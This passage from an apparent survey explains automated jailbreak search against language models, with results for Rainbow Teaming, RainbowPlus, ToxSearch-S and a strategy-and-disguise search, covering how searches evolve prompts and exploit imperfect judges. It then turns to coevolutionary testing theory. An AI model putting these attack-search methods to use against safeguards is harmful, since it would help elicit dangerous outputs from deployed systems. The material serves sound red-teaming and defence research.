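3. A filter discards the child if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. A judge, also a language model, compares this answer with the stored answer to the cell's current prompt and decides which is more unsafe. The winning prompt keeps the cell.

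The search picks weak cells more often than strong ones. It measures strength with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe. If F(z) is this probability for the prompt in cell z, the chance of picking the cell is

p(z) ∝ e^(−F(z)/t)

where a smaller t concentrates the search more heavily on weak cells. The published pseudocode leaves out the minus sign, but the accompanying text says that the search should favour low fitness.

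This example uses invented scores and an archive of three cells, with t = 0.5. The search picks the cell for fraud and role play, where the current prompt scores 0.20. The parent comes from the cell for hacking and slang. The mutator changes its subject to fraud and its style to role play, and the result differs enough from the parent to pass the filter. The judge compares the answers to the new and current prompts four times, swapping their order halfway because language models tend to favour one position. The new answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the new prompt replaces the current one. Llama Guard scores the new answer at 0.70.

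| Cell | Fitness before | Chance of being picked | Fitness after | Chance of being picked next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role play | 0.20 | 59% | 0.70 | 35% |
| Hacking, slang | 0.60 | 26% | 0.60 | 42% |
| Terrorism, hypotheticals | 0.90 | 15% | 0.90 | 23% |

The parent stays in its own cell, which is now the weakest and the most likely to be picked next. Llama Guard's score does not affect the replacement itself. The new prompt would have replaced the old one even if its answer had scored 0.15, as long as the judge preferred that answer.

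### Rainbow Teaming's results

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified the answers to about 92% of the prompts in the archive as unsafe for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the 100 prompts left at the end and exclude discarded prompts. In a typical run, the search could send the target 32,000 prompts.

When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2-chat 7B a short system prompt that emphasised safety, the success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 92% to 51%. The system prompt also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

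They also tested the prompts on other models, counting a prompt as successful if any of four answers was unsafe. On average, prompts succeeded about half as often on other models as on the model they had evolved against, but results varied widely. Prompts evolved against Mistral 7B succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B, while those evolved against Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o. Prompts generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones.

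For the fine-tuning experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests dropped by less than one percentage point.

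Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the whole search again against the fine-tuned model, and the success rate rose back to 39%. The held-out prompts had succeeded only 0.3% of the time. They weren't in the training data, but they were a much easier test than a fresh search because they came from the same procedure aimed at the old model. Retraining code models similarly protected them far better against old failures than against new attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and fine-tuning to make the model more robust, which would turn the experiment into a contest between an attacker and a defender that adapts.

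Rainbow Teaming also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

### Several prompts per cell, species and strategies

An archive with one prompt per cell holds at most 100 prompts on a ten-by-ten grid. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. Its search makes 20 mutations per iteration and scores each resulting answer by the probability that a small version of Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe". Every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6 is added to its cell without replacing any already there. Numeric scores make this practical, because comparing each new prompt with every stored one would take more calls as the archive grew.

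Dang and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations from 100 starting prompts against four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 different prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The main success rates reported for this model, 95.6% for RainbowPlus and 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming, count only the highest-scoring prompt in each RainbowPlus cell, so the archives compared are the same size. On Gemma-2-9b, the gap depended on the starting prompts and was as large as 89% to 3%.

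The 3% result is surprisingly low, since the method originally exceeded 90% on every model tested. The new experiments ran half as many iterations as Samvelyan and colleagues did, and used a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. RainbowPlus may also have sent more prompts to the target. The comparison therefore shows that RainbowPlus outperforms the original method when the mutator is small and the run is short, but not how much of that advantage would remain under the original conditions. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% across 12 models, 3.9 points above AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack, and took about a ninth of the time.

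Both methods need a person to choose the categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, let the categories form during the search. Their method, ToxSearch-S, divides the population into species, which are groups of similar prompts. The distance between prompts u and v is

d(u, v) = 0.7 · d_text(u, v) + 0.3 · d_reply(u, v)

The first term measures how much the prompts differ in meaning. The second measures how much the target's replies differ on eight Perspective scores, including toxicity, insult and threat. Shelar and Desell use a threshold of 0.25, so two prompts with a text distance of 0.2 fall into the same species if their replies differ by 0.1 (a total of 0.17) but not if they differ by 0.5 (a total of 0.29).

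Each species holds at most 25 prompts. A species that makes no progress for seven generations stops producing children but stays in the archive. Prompts that fit no species go into a reserve, where they may later form new species.

Shelar and Desell started from 100 questions and ran the search for 50 generations, five times with species and five times without. Llama 3.1 8B was the only target. The highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, although the paper also mentions a maximum of 1.0 for the version with species. The ten most toxic replies had a median score of 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The difference disappeared at lower scores, with 95% of prompts scoring below about 0.3 in both versions.

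Species therefore seem to help mainly with finding extreme cases, which are also the cases most affected by chance. The paper compares the two versions at the same number of generations but doesn't report how many queries each used, so one may have had more chances to find an extreme case. Shelar and Desell also report that the species are well separated in meaning and differ in how toxic their replies are. Both findings follow partly from how species are defined, because the distance measure already includes meaning and toxicity.

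*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves descriptions of attacks instead of their wording. Each description specifies a persuasion strategy, optionally a second one, a persona and a way of disguising the text. A program assembles the prompt from templates, so mutation and crossover always produce a readable prompt. The search sorts attacks into a grid of 216 cells, defined by six strategies, six disguises and six ranges of prompt length. With a population of 30 and 30 generations, it filled 36 cells.

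Mitra tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model that its developers hadn't specifically trained for safety. Fitness is 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for compliance. An appendix also lists 0.8 as a possible score, without describing which answers receive it. The best scores were 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, 0.4 for Claude and 1.0 for Devstral. The best combination of strategy and disguise varied by model.

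Claude's answers scored 0.4 at best under every strategy, which provided little signal for selection. Mitra acknowledges that this doesn't show that a larger search would fail.

Two features of the experiment limit what its scores can show. Every prompt used the same vague placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, so even a cooperative answer might contain nothing dangerous. There were also only 36 pairs of strategy and disguise to search. Thirty generations of 30 members would be enough to try each pair 25 times, so a tester could simply have run them all.

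| Search | What it keeps | Size of run | Targets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | One prompt in each of 100 cells | 2,000 iterations, usually in batches of 16 | Llama 2 (7B to 70B), Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | At least 90% of final prompts succeed |
| RainbowPlus | Every prompt that scores above 0.6 | 100 starting prompts, 1,000 iterations | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B | 95.6% on Ministral for the best prompt per cell |
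| ToxSearch-S | Up to 25 prompts in each species | 100 starting prompts, 50 generations, five runs | Llama 3.1 8B | Peak toxicity of 0.73, against 0.47 without species |
| Mitra's search | One strategy in each of 216 cells | Population of 30, 30 generations | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Devstral-small-2 | Best fitness between 0.4 and 1.0 |

The results in the last column can't be compared across methods, because each row uses a different measure of success and a different judge. None of the targets is a leading model of 2026.

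### How a search exploits its judge

A search that uses a judge's verdict as fitness also selects for prompts that the judge wrongly flags. When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts draw a harmful answer, and that the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless answers. It will flag 90 real failures and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged prompts actually draw a harmful answer.

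Samvelyan and colleagues observed this effect when they replaced their judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's numeric score. The archive did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which was not used in the search. It also almost stopped changing once its prompts reached Llama Guard's maximum score, because no new prompt could score higher. With comparisons, the archive kept changing even after successful prompts had filled it.

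This experiment casts some doubt on RainbowPlus, which uses a numeric score from Llama Guard. In the comparison with Rainbow Teaming, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard guided the search and an 8-billion-parameter version measured the results. The two models belong to the same family and may share mistakes, although Dang and colleagues describe the larger one as independent. A judge from another developer would better show how much of the improvement over Rainbow Teaming is real.

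The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues evolved 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Llama Guard classified 66 of the prompts as successful, while the benchmark's classifier accepted eight. In a separate test on cyberattacks, the automatic judge marked every prompt in the archive as a success against all four targets, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

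When four of the researchers labelled 100 answers from the main experiment, they agreed with each other only 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. This is reassuring about average answers, but the prompts that a search selects are the most likely to have benefited from a judging error.

Mitra more recently measured the errors of a judge that looks for standard refusal phrases. A manual check of 50 randomly chosen answers found that the judge had misclassified about 12%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. Most of the errors were ambiguous answers scored as refusals, and none were refusals scored as compliance. The judge's errors here would therefore have hidden promising prompts more often than they created false successes.

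Testers can limit the problem by using a second judge only to score the final prompts, and by checking the highest-scoring answers by hand instead of a random sample. They can detect some kinds of failure without a judge, for example by planting a secret in the target's instructions and checking whether it appears in the answer.

### What search adds to repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to search is plain resampling. Chouldechova and colleagues used it on Llama 2 7B Chat and succeeded on 83% of requests with 50 tries per request. If every request were equally likely to succeed, that would be a success rate of about 3.5% per answer. When Samvelyan and colleagues resent each of their evolved prompts to the same model four times, 95% of the prompts drew at least one unsafe answer, or about 53% per answer on the same assumption.

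This suggests that search can find prompts on which a model fails often, whereas resampling mostly finds rare failures. The two experiments used different requests, judges and possibly randomness settings, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Rainbow Teaming could also choose its own requests within each category and settle on ones the model was more willing to answer, which probably explains some of the reliability in the main experiment. When it had to elicit the specific behaviours in JailbreakBench instead, it succeeded on 41 of 100 by Llama Guard's count, with ten prompts per behaviour and four answers to each prompt.

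A tester can also sample new prompts instead of new answers. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version of their method that writes every prompt from scratch but still keeps the best one in each cell. It found fewer successful prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B than the full method, which builds on earlier prompts. They repeated the comparison in a search for trivia questions that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gets wrong and the 70-billion-parameter version gets right. The full method filled 97% of the grid with an average fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 for fresh sampling, and its questions were more varied. These results are the clearest evidence that building on earlier prompts helps, although the advantage was modest in the trivia test.

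EvoTox provides some support. It drew more toxic replies than its baselines under the same testing budget, on five models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Shelar and Desell note that random search was one of those baselines.

Quality-diversity methods are also meant to produce varied prompts, but a full grid can exaggerate that variety. Rainbow Teaming files each prompt under the category the mutator was targeting, without checking that the prompt belongs there, and one prompt can often fit several categories. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that discards children too similar to their parents, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts across many cells and the prompts' wording became much more alike. An archive of 100 successful prompts may therefore represent far fewer than 100 separate weaknesses.

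## How tests and the systems they test can evolve together

Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts and fine-tuned the target model in separate steps. Coevolution changes both the tests and the candidates in a single search. A candidate is whatever is under test, such as a program, a model or a defence.

### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used coevolution to look for short sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions if they are in the wrong order. A network with fewer comparisons takes less computation to run, or less hardware to build as a circuit.

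For example, a network for three numbers that compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, must compare positions 1 and 2 again to sort every list. Without that last comparison, it sorts every list of zeros and ones except 1, 1, 0, which comes out as 1, 0, 1. A test drawn at random from the eight possible lists therefore misses the fault seven times out of eight.

Lists of zeros and ones are enough to test a sorting network, because a network that sorts all of them sorts any list. For 16 numbers there are 2^16, or 65,536, such lists.

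Hillis worked on networks that sort 16 numbers, which mathematicians had been shortening since 1962. His networks had between 60 and 120 comparisons and began with the same 32 as most of the best known networks. He placed 65,536 of them on a grid, scored each by the share of randomly sampled lists it sorted, and let the better half breed with their neighbours. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 record.

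Hillis found two reasons for this. The population settled on a few reasonable networks that could not improve without first getting worse. The tests had also become too easy. After a few generations almost all viable networks sorted most of the random lists, so the scores were little help in telling which networks were better.

He then added a second population, the "parasites", on the same grid. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists and was tested only against the network at its own location. The network scored points for lists it sorted, and the parasite scored points for lists the network failed to sort. Both populations bred from their fittest members. When a flawed network spread across the grid, parasites that exposed its flaw scored well in many places and spread too, which pushed the networks away from that design.

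| Source of the 16-number network | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, without coevolving tests | 65 |
| Hillis, with coevolving tests | 61 |

Coevolution produced a network within one comparison of the best then known. Hillis writes that coevolution was consistently better and faster than the simpler method, but he reports only the best network from each, without the number of runs or how much their results varied. Some of the coevolutionary runs also lasted tens of thousands of generations, though the extra time might not have helped the simpler method, which usually stopped improving after a few hundred.

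It is also unclear how much of the gain required the tests to evolve. Hillis tried two simpler schemes, varying the tests over time and varying them across the grid, but he describes only coevolution in detail because it gave the most interesting results.

### The interaction matrix

In an interaction matrix, each row is a candidate, each column is a test, and each cell holds the outcome G(s, t) of running test t on candidate s. In the simplest case, G is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

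The matrix is often too large to fill in. For Hillis's population and all possible lists of zeros and ones, it would have more than four billion cells, and the rows would change in every generation. His grid reduced the work by testing each network on only 10 to 20 lists at a time.

Popovici (2017), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization*, identifies the number of evaluations needed to measure quality as the main difference from ordinary optimisation. An ordinary search can measure a candidate's quality in one evaluation, but here quality depends on a whole row of outcomes, and even an estimate usually takes several evaluations. Popovici also contrasts this setting with supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives a fixed set of labelled examples. A coevolutionary search can choose any pairing and run an evaluation to get its outcome. The oracle for adversarial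 tests therefore has to work on inputs that nobody has seen before.

The following invented matrix has three programs, A, B and C, and four tests.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs that fail | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If a test's fitness is the number of programs that fail it, T4 is the fittest test, and the search will keep it and breed more tests like it. But T4 gives every program the same result, so it is as useless as T1 for deciding which program should survive. If all the tests were like T4, selection could not favor any program over another. This problem is called disengagement.

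The matrix also doesn't show why every program fails T4. T4 may be a valid test that is too hard for these programs, or its expected output may be wrong. Hillis could safely reward tests for causing failures because every list has a correct order that a good enough sorting network will produce. A test of generated code or a language model isn't guaranteed to have a correct answer that a good enough system will produce.

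### Scoring tests by the distinctions they make

A better measure of a test is how many pairs of candidates it separates. Test t makes a distinction between candidates a and b if a does better on it:

dist(t, a, b) = 1 if G(a, t) > G(b, t), and 0 otherwise

The fitness of t is the sum of these values over all ordered pairs of candidates. T2 makes two distinctions, because A passes it and both B and C fail. T3 also makes two, placing B above both A and C. T1 and T4 make none.

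For a pass-fail test, the number of distinctions is the number of candidates that pass multiplied by the number that fail. It is highest when half the candidates pass. In a population of 100, a test that 50 candidates pass makes 2,500 distinctions, while a test that one candidate passes makes 99.

If a new program passes T4, the test now makes three distinctions, and a search that has already discarded T4 has to find it again. This is one reason to keep old tests in an archive.

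Counting distinctions also doesn't filter out every bad test. Suppose T2 expects the wrong output, and A passes only because it has the same bug. T2 still makes two distinctions, but both favour the faulty program. Counting distinctions removes any test, valid or invalid, that every candidate fails, but it doesn't show whether a test favours the correct candidate.

### When a few tests can stand in for all of them

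The matrix can also be used to compare candidates without adding up their results. Each test counts as a separate objective, and the dominance rule is the same as in NSGA-II: one candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. A dominates C because A passes T2, which C fails, and their results on the other tests are the same. B dominates C in the same way because of T3. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since each passes a test that the other fails.

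A comparison based on four tests might change if someone ran a fifth. In 2003, de Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, proved that under certain conditions a limited set of tests gives the same verdicts on dominance as all possible tests would. They assume that each candidate has a number of underlying abilities, which nobody can observe directly. The ideal comparison would apply dominance to these abilities. Their theorem requires two things:

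1. **Tests reflect abilities.** Candidate a is better than b at some ability if and only if at least one possible test gives a the higher score.
2. **The chosen set is complete.** Whenever any possible test puts a above b, some test in the chosen set also does.

If both hold, a dominates b on the chosen tests exactly when a dominates b on the underlying abilities.

To prove this, suppose a dominates b on the chosen tests, but b is better at some ability. By condition 1, some possible test gives b the higher score. By condition 2, the chosen set also contains a test that does so. This contradicts the assumption that a does at least as well on every chosen test, so b can't be better at any ability. Since a does strictly better on one chosen test, condition 1 also means that a is better at some ability. The argument in the other direction works the same way.

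The required set is small because it needs at most one test for each ordered pair of candidates. De Jong and Pollack give the limit as n² tests for n candidates, but n(n − 1) are enough because no candidate needs to be separated from itself. For 100 candidates, that is 9,900 tests, however many tests are possible. In the example, T2 and T3 make every distinction that the four tests make, so the tester could drop T1 and T4 without changing any verdict on A, B and C.

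However, a complete set is complete only for the candidates in the matrix. If a new program D passes T1 and T4 but fails T2 and T3, it gets the same results as C on the reduced set, even though T4 distinguishes them.

A tester also usually can't confirm that a set of tests is complete. None of the four tests ranks C above A, but an untried test might. De Jong and Pollack guarantee completeness only in the limit, for a procedure that could generate any possible test and that keeps every test that makes a new distinction.

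Condition 1 rules out misleading tests, such as one with a wrong expected output that favours a faulty program. The theorem also treats each outcome as fixed. Because language models sample their answers, a test can distinguish two equally good models, or two runs of the same model, purely by chance.

A complete set also doesn't preserve averages. Suppose a test suite contains 99 tests that behave like T2 and one that behaves like T3. A passes 99% of the suite and B passes 1%. On the reduced set of T2 and T3, each passes half. The reduced set correctly shows that neither program dominates the other, but it would badly mislead a tester who wants to know which fails less often.

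De Jong and Pollack turned the theorem into an algorithm called DELPHI. A new candidate may replace an existing one only if the new one dominates the old one on the current tests. A new test may replace only its own parent, and only if it makes every distinction the parent makes and at least one more.

De Jong and Pollack tried the algorithm on artificial problems in which candidates and tests are lists of numbers, with each number representing an ability. In the harder problem, a test compares itself with a candidate only at the position of the test's highest number. The test (2, 7), for example, checks whether a candidate's second number is at least 7, so (0, 8) passes and (9, 3) fails. If all the surviving tests check the second number, candidates can lose their first ability without penalty, which De Jong and Pollack call over-specialisation.

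The experiments used lists of five numbers, with mutations biased so that 86% of those that raised one number lowered another, usually by more. Progress was measured by each candidate's lowest number, averaged over 100 runs. The only methods that kept improving were those in which a new test could replace just its own parent. When a test could replace any test it dominated, the candidates lost some abilities while gaining others. This supports the idea that a search needs to preserve different kinds of tests, but the problems were built around clear, separate abilities and had no noise.

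In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues address the more practical problem of choosing which of many trained policies to deploy without testing each one under every condition. Their method picks a small set of tests from a larger pool, using relatively few sample evaluations. It treats the choice as a two-player game and has a proven robustness guarantee.

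### What counts as a solution

Dominance often leaves several candidates, so a tester may need another rule to choose between them. A solution concept is the rule that determines which candidates count as solutions. Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, lists several that researchers use in coevolution, including the four below. Service also argues that this framework doesn't require evolution, and replaces it with other black-box methods such as simulated annealing and beam search.

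In the formulas, s is a candidate, t is one of n tests, and G(s, t) is the candidate's score on the test.

**Best average** selects the candidate with the highest mean score:

arg max_s (1/n) Σ_t G(s, t)

**Best worst case** selects the candidate whose lowest score is highest:

arg max_s min_t G(s, t)

The **Pareto set** contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates:

{ s : there is no s′ with G(s′, t) ≥ G(s, t) for all t and G(s′, t) > G(s, t) for some t }

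A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each strategy can be a random mixture. Let p be a probability distribution over candidates, q a distribution over tests, and G(p, q) the expected score when both sides draw at random. If every point the candidate gains is a point the tester loses, p* and q* are in equilibrium when

G(p, q*) ≤ G(p*, q*) ≤ G(p*, q) for all p and q

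These rules can choose different candidates from the same matrix. In this invented example, the candidates are four language models, the tests are two families of attack, and each score is the share of safe answers.

| Model | Role play | Disguised text | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| L | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| N | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

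K has the best average and L has the best worst case. The Pareto set contains K, L and M, and excludes only N, which does worse than L against both attacks.

At the Nash equilibrium, the defender uses K and M with equal probability and leaves out L. This mixture gives safe answers half of the time against either attack, since (0.9 + 0.1)/2 and (0.3 + 0.7)/2 are both 0.5. The attacker uses role play a third of the time and disguised text the other two thirds. Against this, K and M each score 0.5, L scores 0.4 and N about 0.23, so the defender can't do better by switching.

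In a contest like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender who chooses models at random gets the best worst case by following the Nash equilibrium. This guarantees 0.5, which is better than L's 0.4. But the guarantee holds only if the attacker can't tell which model will answer. It also covers only a single attempt, and an attacker who can keep retrying will eventually reach the model that is weaker against that attack.

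Each rule has weaknesses when the tests come from a search. The average depends on how many tests of each kind the search happens to produce. With equal numbers of both attacks, K averages 0.60 and M averages 0.40. If nine tenths of the tests use disguised text, M averages 0.64 and K averages 0.36. K has the best average only when role play makes up more than a third of the tests.

A program's worst score doesn't depend on these proportions, but a single bad test can determine it. In the matrix of A, B and C, every program fails T4, so each has a worst score of 0. Even without T4, each program fails at least one other test, so comparing worst scores still can't choose between them.

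The Pareto set avoids both problems but tends to grow with the number of tests, because each new test may give another candidate an advantage over the others. With enough varied tests, the set may contain almost every candidate.

The choice of solution concept hardly mattered for Hillis, because a network that sorts every list has the best possible average and worst case, and no other network can dominate it. Popovici contrasts sorting networks with the design of water pipes, where an engineer has only a few automatic valves and wants the system to keep working after many kinds of damage. No layout handles all damage perfectly, and the engineer wouldn't recognise the best one. Testing language models for robustness is usually more like designing pipes than designing sorting networks, so the tester needs to choose the solution concept before the search begins.

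### A few dimensions behind many tests

A set of tests may be much less varied than its size suggests. If every program that fails an easy test also fails a harder one, both tests probably measure the same skill at different levels. In *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, Jaśkowski and Krawiec use this idea, from earlier work by Anthony Bucci and colleagues, to arrange tests along a few axes. They suggest that the axes for chess might include control of the centre, use of the knights and skill in endgames.

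Two tests can share an axis if the candidates that fail one are a strict subset of those that fail the other. The harder test is the one that more candidates fail. A candidate's position on the axis is the hardest test it passes, and it also passes every easier test on that axis.

A set of axes is correct if it preserves all the relations of dominance between candidates. In symbols, where pᵢ(s) is the position of s on axis i and s₁ ≤ s₂ means that s₂ passes every test that s₁ passes,

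s₁ ≤ s₂ if and only if pᵢ(s₁) ≤ pᵢ(s₂) for every axis i

The dimension of the problem is the smallest number of axes that achieves this. The example with A, B and C has two dimensions, one measured by T2 and the other by T3. On these axes, A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0, 0). A single axis can't work, because it would have to put A above B or B above A.

Jaśkowski and Krawiec illustrate the method with a small version of Nim, a game in which players take sticks from piles. Merging strategies that always produce the same results reduces the 144 strategies to six for the first player, which serve as candidates, and nine for the second, which serve as tests. The nine tests reduce to two axes, one with three tests of increasing difficulty and the other with a single test. These four tests are therefore enough to preserve every relation between the six candidates.

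A quick way to find axes is to sort all the tests into as few ordered chains as possible. This method can overcount the axes, as in the Nim example, where it produces three chains when two are enough. The count can also change when new candidates or tests are added to the matrix.

This approach could help estimate how many separate weaknesses a full Rainbow Teaming archive represents, but it requires results from several models. A search against one target fills only one row of the matrix, which leaves no pairs of models to compare. The tester would also have to run all the prompts on other models, or on several versions of the same one.

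Random outcomes are a further obstacle. Suppose X and Y pass an easy test and Z fails it, while only X passes a harder test of the same skill. The two tests fit on one axis. If X fails the easy test once by bad luck, then X and Z fail the easy test, while Y and Z fail the hard one. Neither set of failures contains the other, so the method needs a second axis for one skill. With language models, a tester would probably need to average many answers from each model on each test and ignore small differences.

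### Comparing ways to score tests

Counting distinctions makes sense in theory, but it also has to help the search. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) compared four scoring methods on a problem small enough to run every possible test. It appeared online in 2019, but its newest references date from 2007.

The task uses a row of nine cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell updates its value based on its own current value and those of its two neighbours on either side. A candidate is an update rule that should eventually turn every cell to whichever value was in the majority at the start. Each of the 2^9, or 512, possible starting rows is a test.

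The four methods score tests as follows, and score candidates in a corresponding way.

| Method | How a test earns fitness |
|---|---|
| Average score | The share of candidates that fail it |
| Weighted score | As above, but failures by strong candidates count for more |
| Average informativeness | 70% average score, 30% number of distinctions |
| Weighted informativeness | As above, but each distinction is worth less if many tests make it |

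The weighting in the last method discourages duplicate tests. If a search adds a copy of T2 to the earlier example, each copy gets half the credit for placing A above B and above C. T3 keeps full credit for its own distinctions, because no other test makes them.

Yo and de Jong evolved 100 candidates against 64 tests for 200 generations. Their baseline was an ordinary genetic algorithm that evaluated every candidate on all 512 tests, which took 51,200 evaluations per generation, compared with 6,400 for coevolution. They ran each method ten times and judged it by how many of the 512 tests its best candidate passed. They also measured how closely candidates' scores during coevolution correlated with their scores on all the tests.

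For the same number of evaluations, all four coevolutionary methods did better than the baseline, especially early on. Weighted informativeness did best throughout, advancing about as fast per generation as the baseline with an eighth of the evaluations. The other three methods advanced more slowly per generation. Average informativeness and the weighted score produced candidates of similar quality, so most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding distinctions that few other tests make.

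Weighted informativeness also gave the most accurate scores during the search. For all four methods, correlation with the true scores was high at first, when the tests were still random, and fell as the tests evolved. In individual runs the correlation sometimes became negative, meaning that the search tended to rank better candidates below worse ones, even on a problem this simple.

The differences between the methods are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Yo and de Jong averaged the ten runs and compared two methods generation by generation, which gave p-values as small as 10⁻⁸⁰. But the results in one generation depend heavily on those in the previous one, so 200 generations don't provide 200 independent comparisons. Comparing the ten separate runs would have given a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

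The balance between failures and distinctions also matters. After scaling the number of distinctions so that the highest count becomes 1 and the lowest 0, average informativeness is

F(t) = 0.3 · (scaled distinctions) + 0.7 · (share of candidates that fail)

Applied to the earlier example, the formula puts the two useful tests ahead of T4, but not by much.

| Test | Share that fail | Distinctions | F(t) |
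|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.77 |
| T3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.77 |
| T4 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The order can reverse in a larger population. A test that half of the candidates pass makes as many distinctions as possible but scores only 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, while a test that everyone fails scores 0.70. Giving distinctions a weight of more than one third would rank the more informative test first. Yo and de Jong chose their weights partly from pilot experiments, and these weights may suit the majority problem well. A search that sometimes produces invalid tests would probably need to give distinctions more weight.

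Yo and de Jong also evolved small programs to decide whether a string of six bits contains an odd number of ones. On this problem, however, the ordinary genetic algorithm outperformed all the coevolutionary methods, of which weighted informativeness was again the best. Yo and de Jong suggest that the same settings didn't suit both populations, because the candidates were tree-shaped programs and the tests were strings of bits. They also note that other researchers had already tuned the ordinary algorithm for this problem. Another possible reason is that six bits allow only 64 different inputs, so running every test takes little computation and coevolution can't save much of it.

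## Why coevolution stalls or goes in circles, and what keeps it improving

The main attraction of coevolution is that the tests can get harder as the candidates get better. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) point out that competition between learners can produce a useful sequence of lessons without anyone designing it. But it doesn't always. In Yo and de Jong's experiments, the scores sometimes favoured worse candidates, and an ordinary genetic algorithm did better than coevolution on one of the two problems. Most of the ways coevolution fails arise because a candidate's fitness depends on the opponents it happens to meet.

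### Why a score against current rivals can't prove progress

If candidates and tests improve at the same rate, candidates may pass half of the current tests in every generation, so their fitness stays at 0.5 even though they are getting better. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In a single population where every match has one winner and one loser, the average win rate is 0.5 however skilled the players become.

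Matches between generations give more information. The table shows two invented runs. Each number is the share of one generation's tests that one generation's candidates pass.

| Candidates | Run 1: first tests | Run 1: second tests | Run 1: third tests | Run 2: first tests | Run 2: second tests | Run 2: third tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
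| Second generation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Third generation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Every generation in both runs scores 0.5 against its own generation's tests, so a graph of fitness over time would show the same flat line for both. But in run 1, each generation does better than the last against every set of tests. In run 2, the third generation passes only 20% of the first generation's tests, though the second generation passed 80% of them.

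To fill in such a table, a tester has to store old candidates and tests. Researchers call the full set of matches a master tournament and often draw the results as a CIAO plot ("current individual against ancestral opponents"). Cartlidge (2004, *Rules of Engagement*) found that these plots can be ambiguous and recommended using other visualisations alongside them.

Matches between generations still involve only opponents from one run, and the two sides may simply have become good at beating each other. An outside panel of opponents helps with this. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, evolved system prompts for a language model that negotiates over three items. They recorded two scores for each prompt aᵢ:

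φᵢ = average of m(aᵢ, aⱼ) over a sample of current rivals aⱼ

θᵢ = average of m(aᵢ, b) over a panel of opponents b, fixed at the start

Here m is the expected score in a match. The search selects on φ and never uses θ, so θ works as an independent measure.

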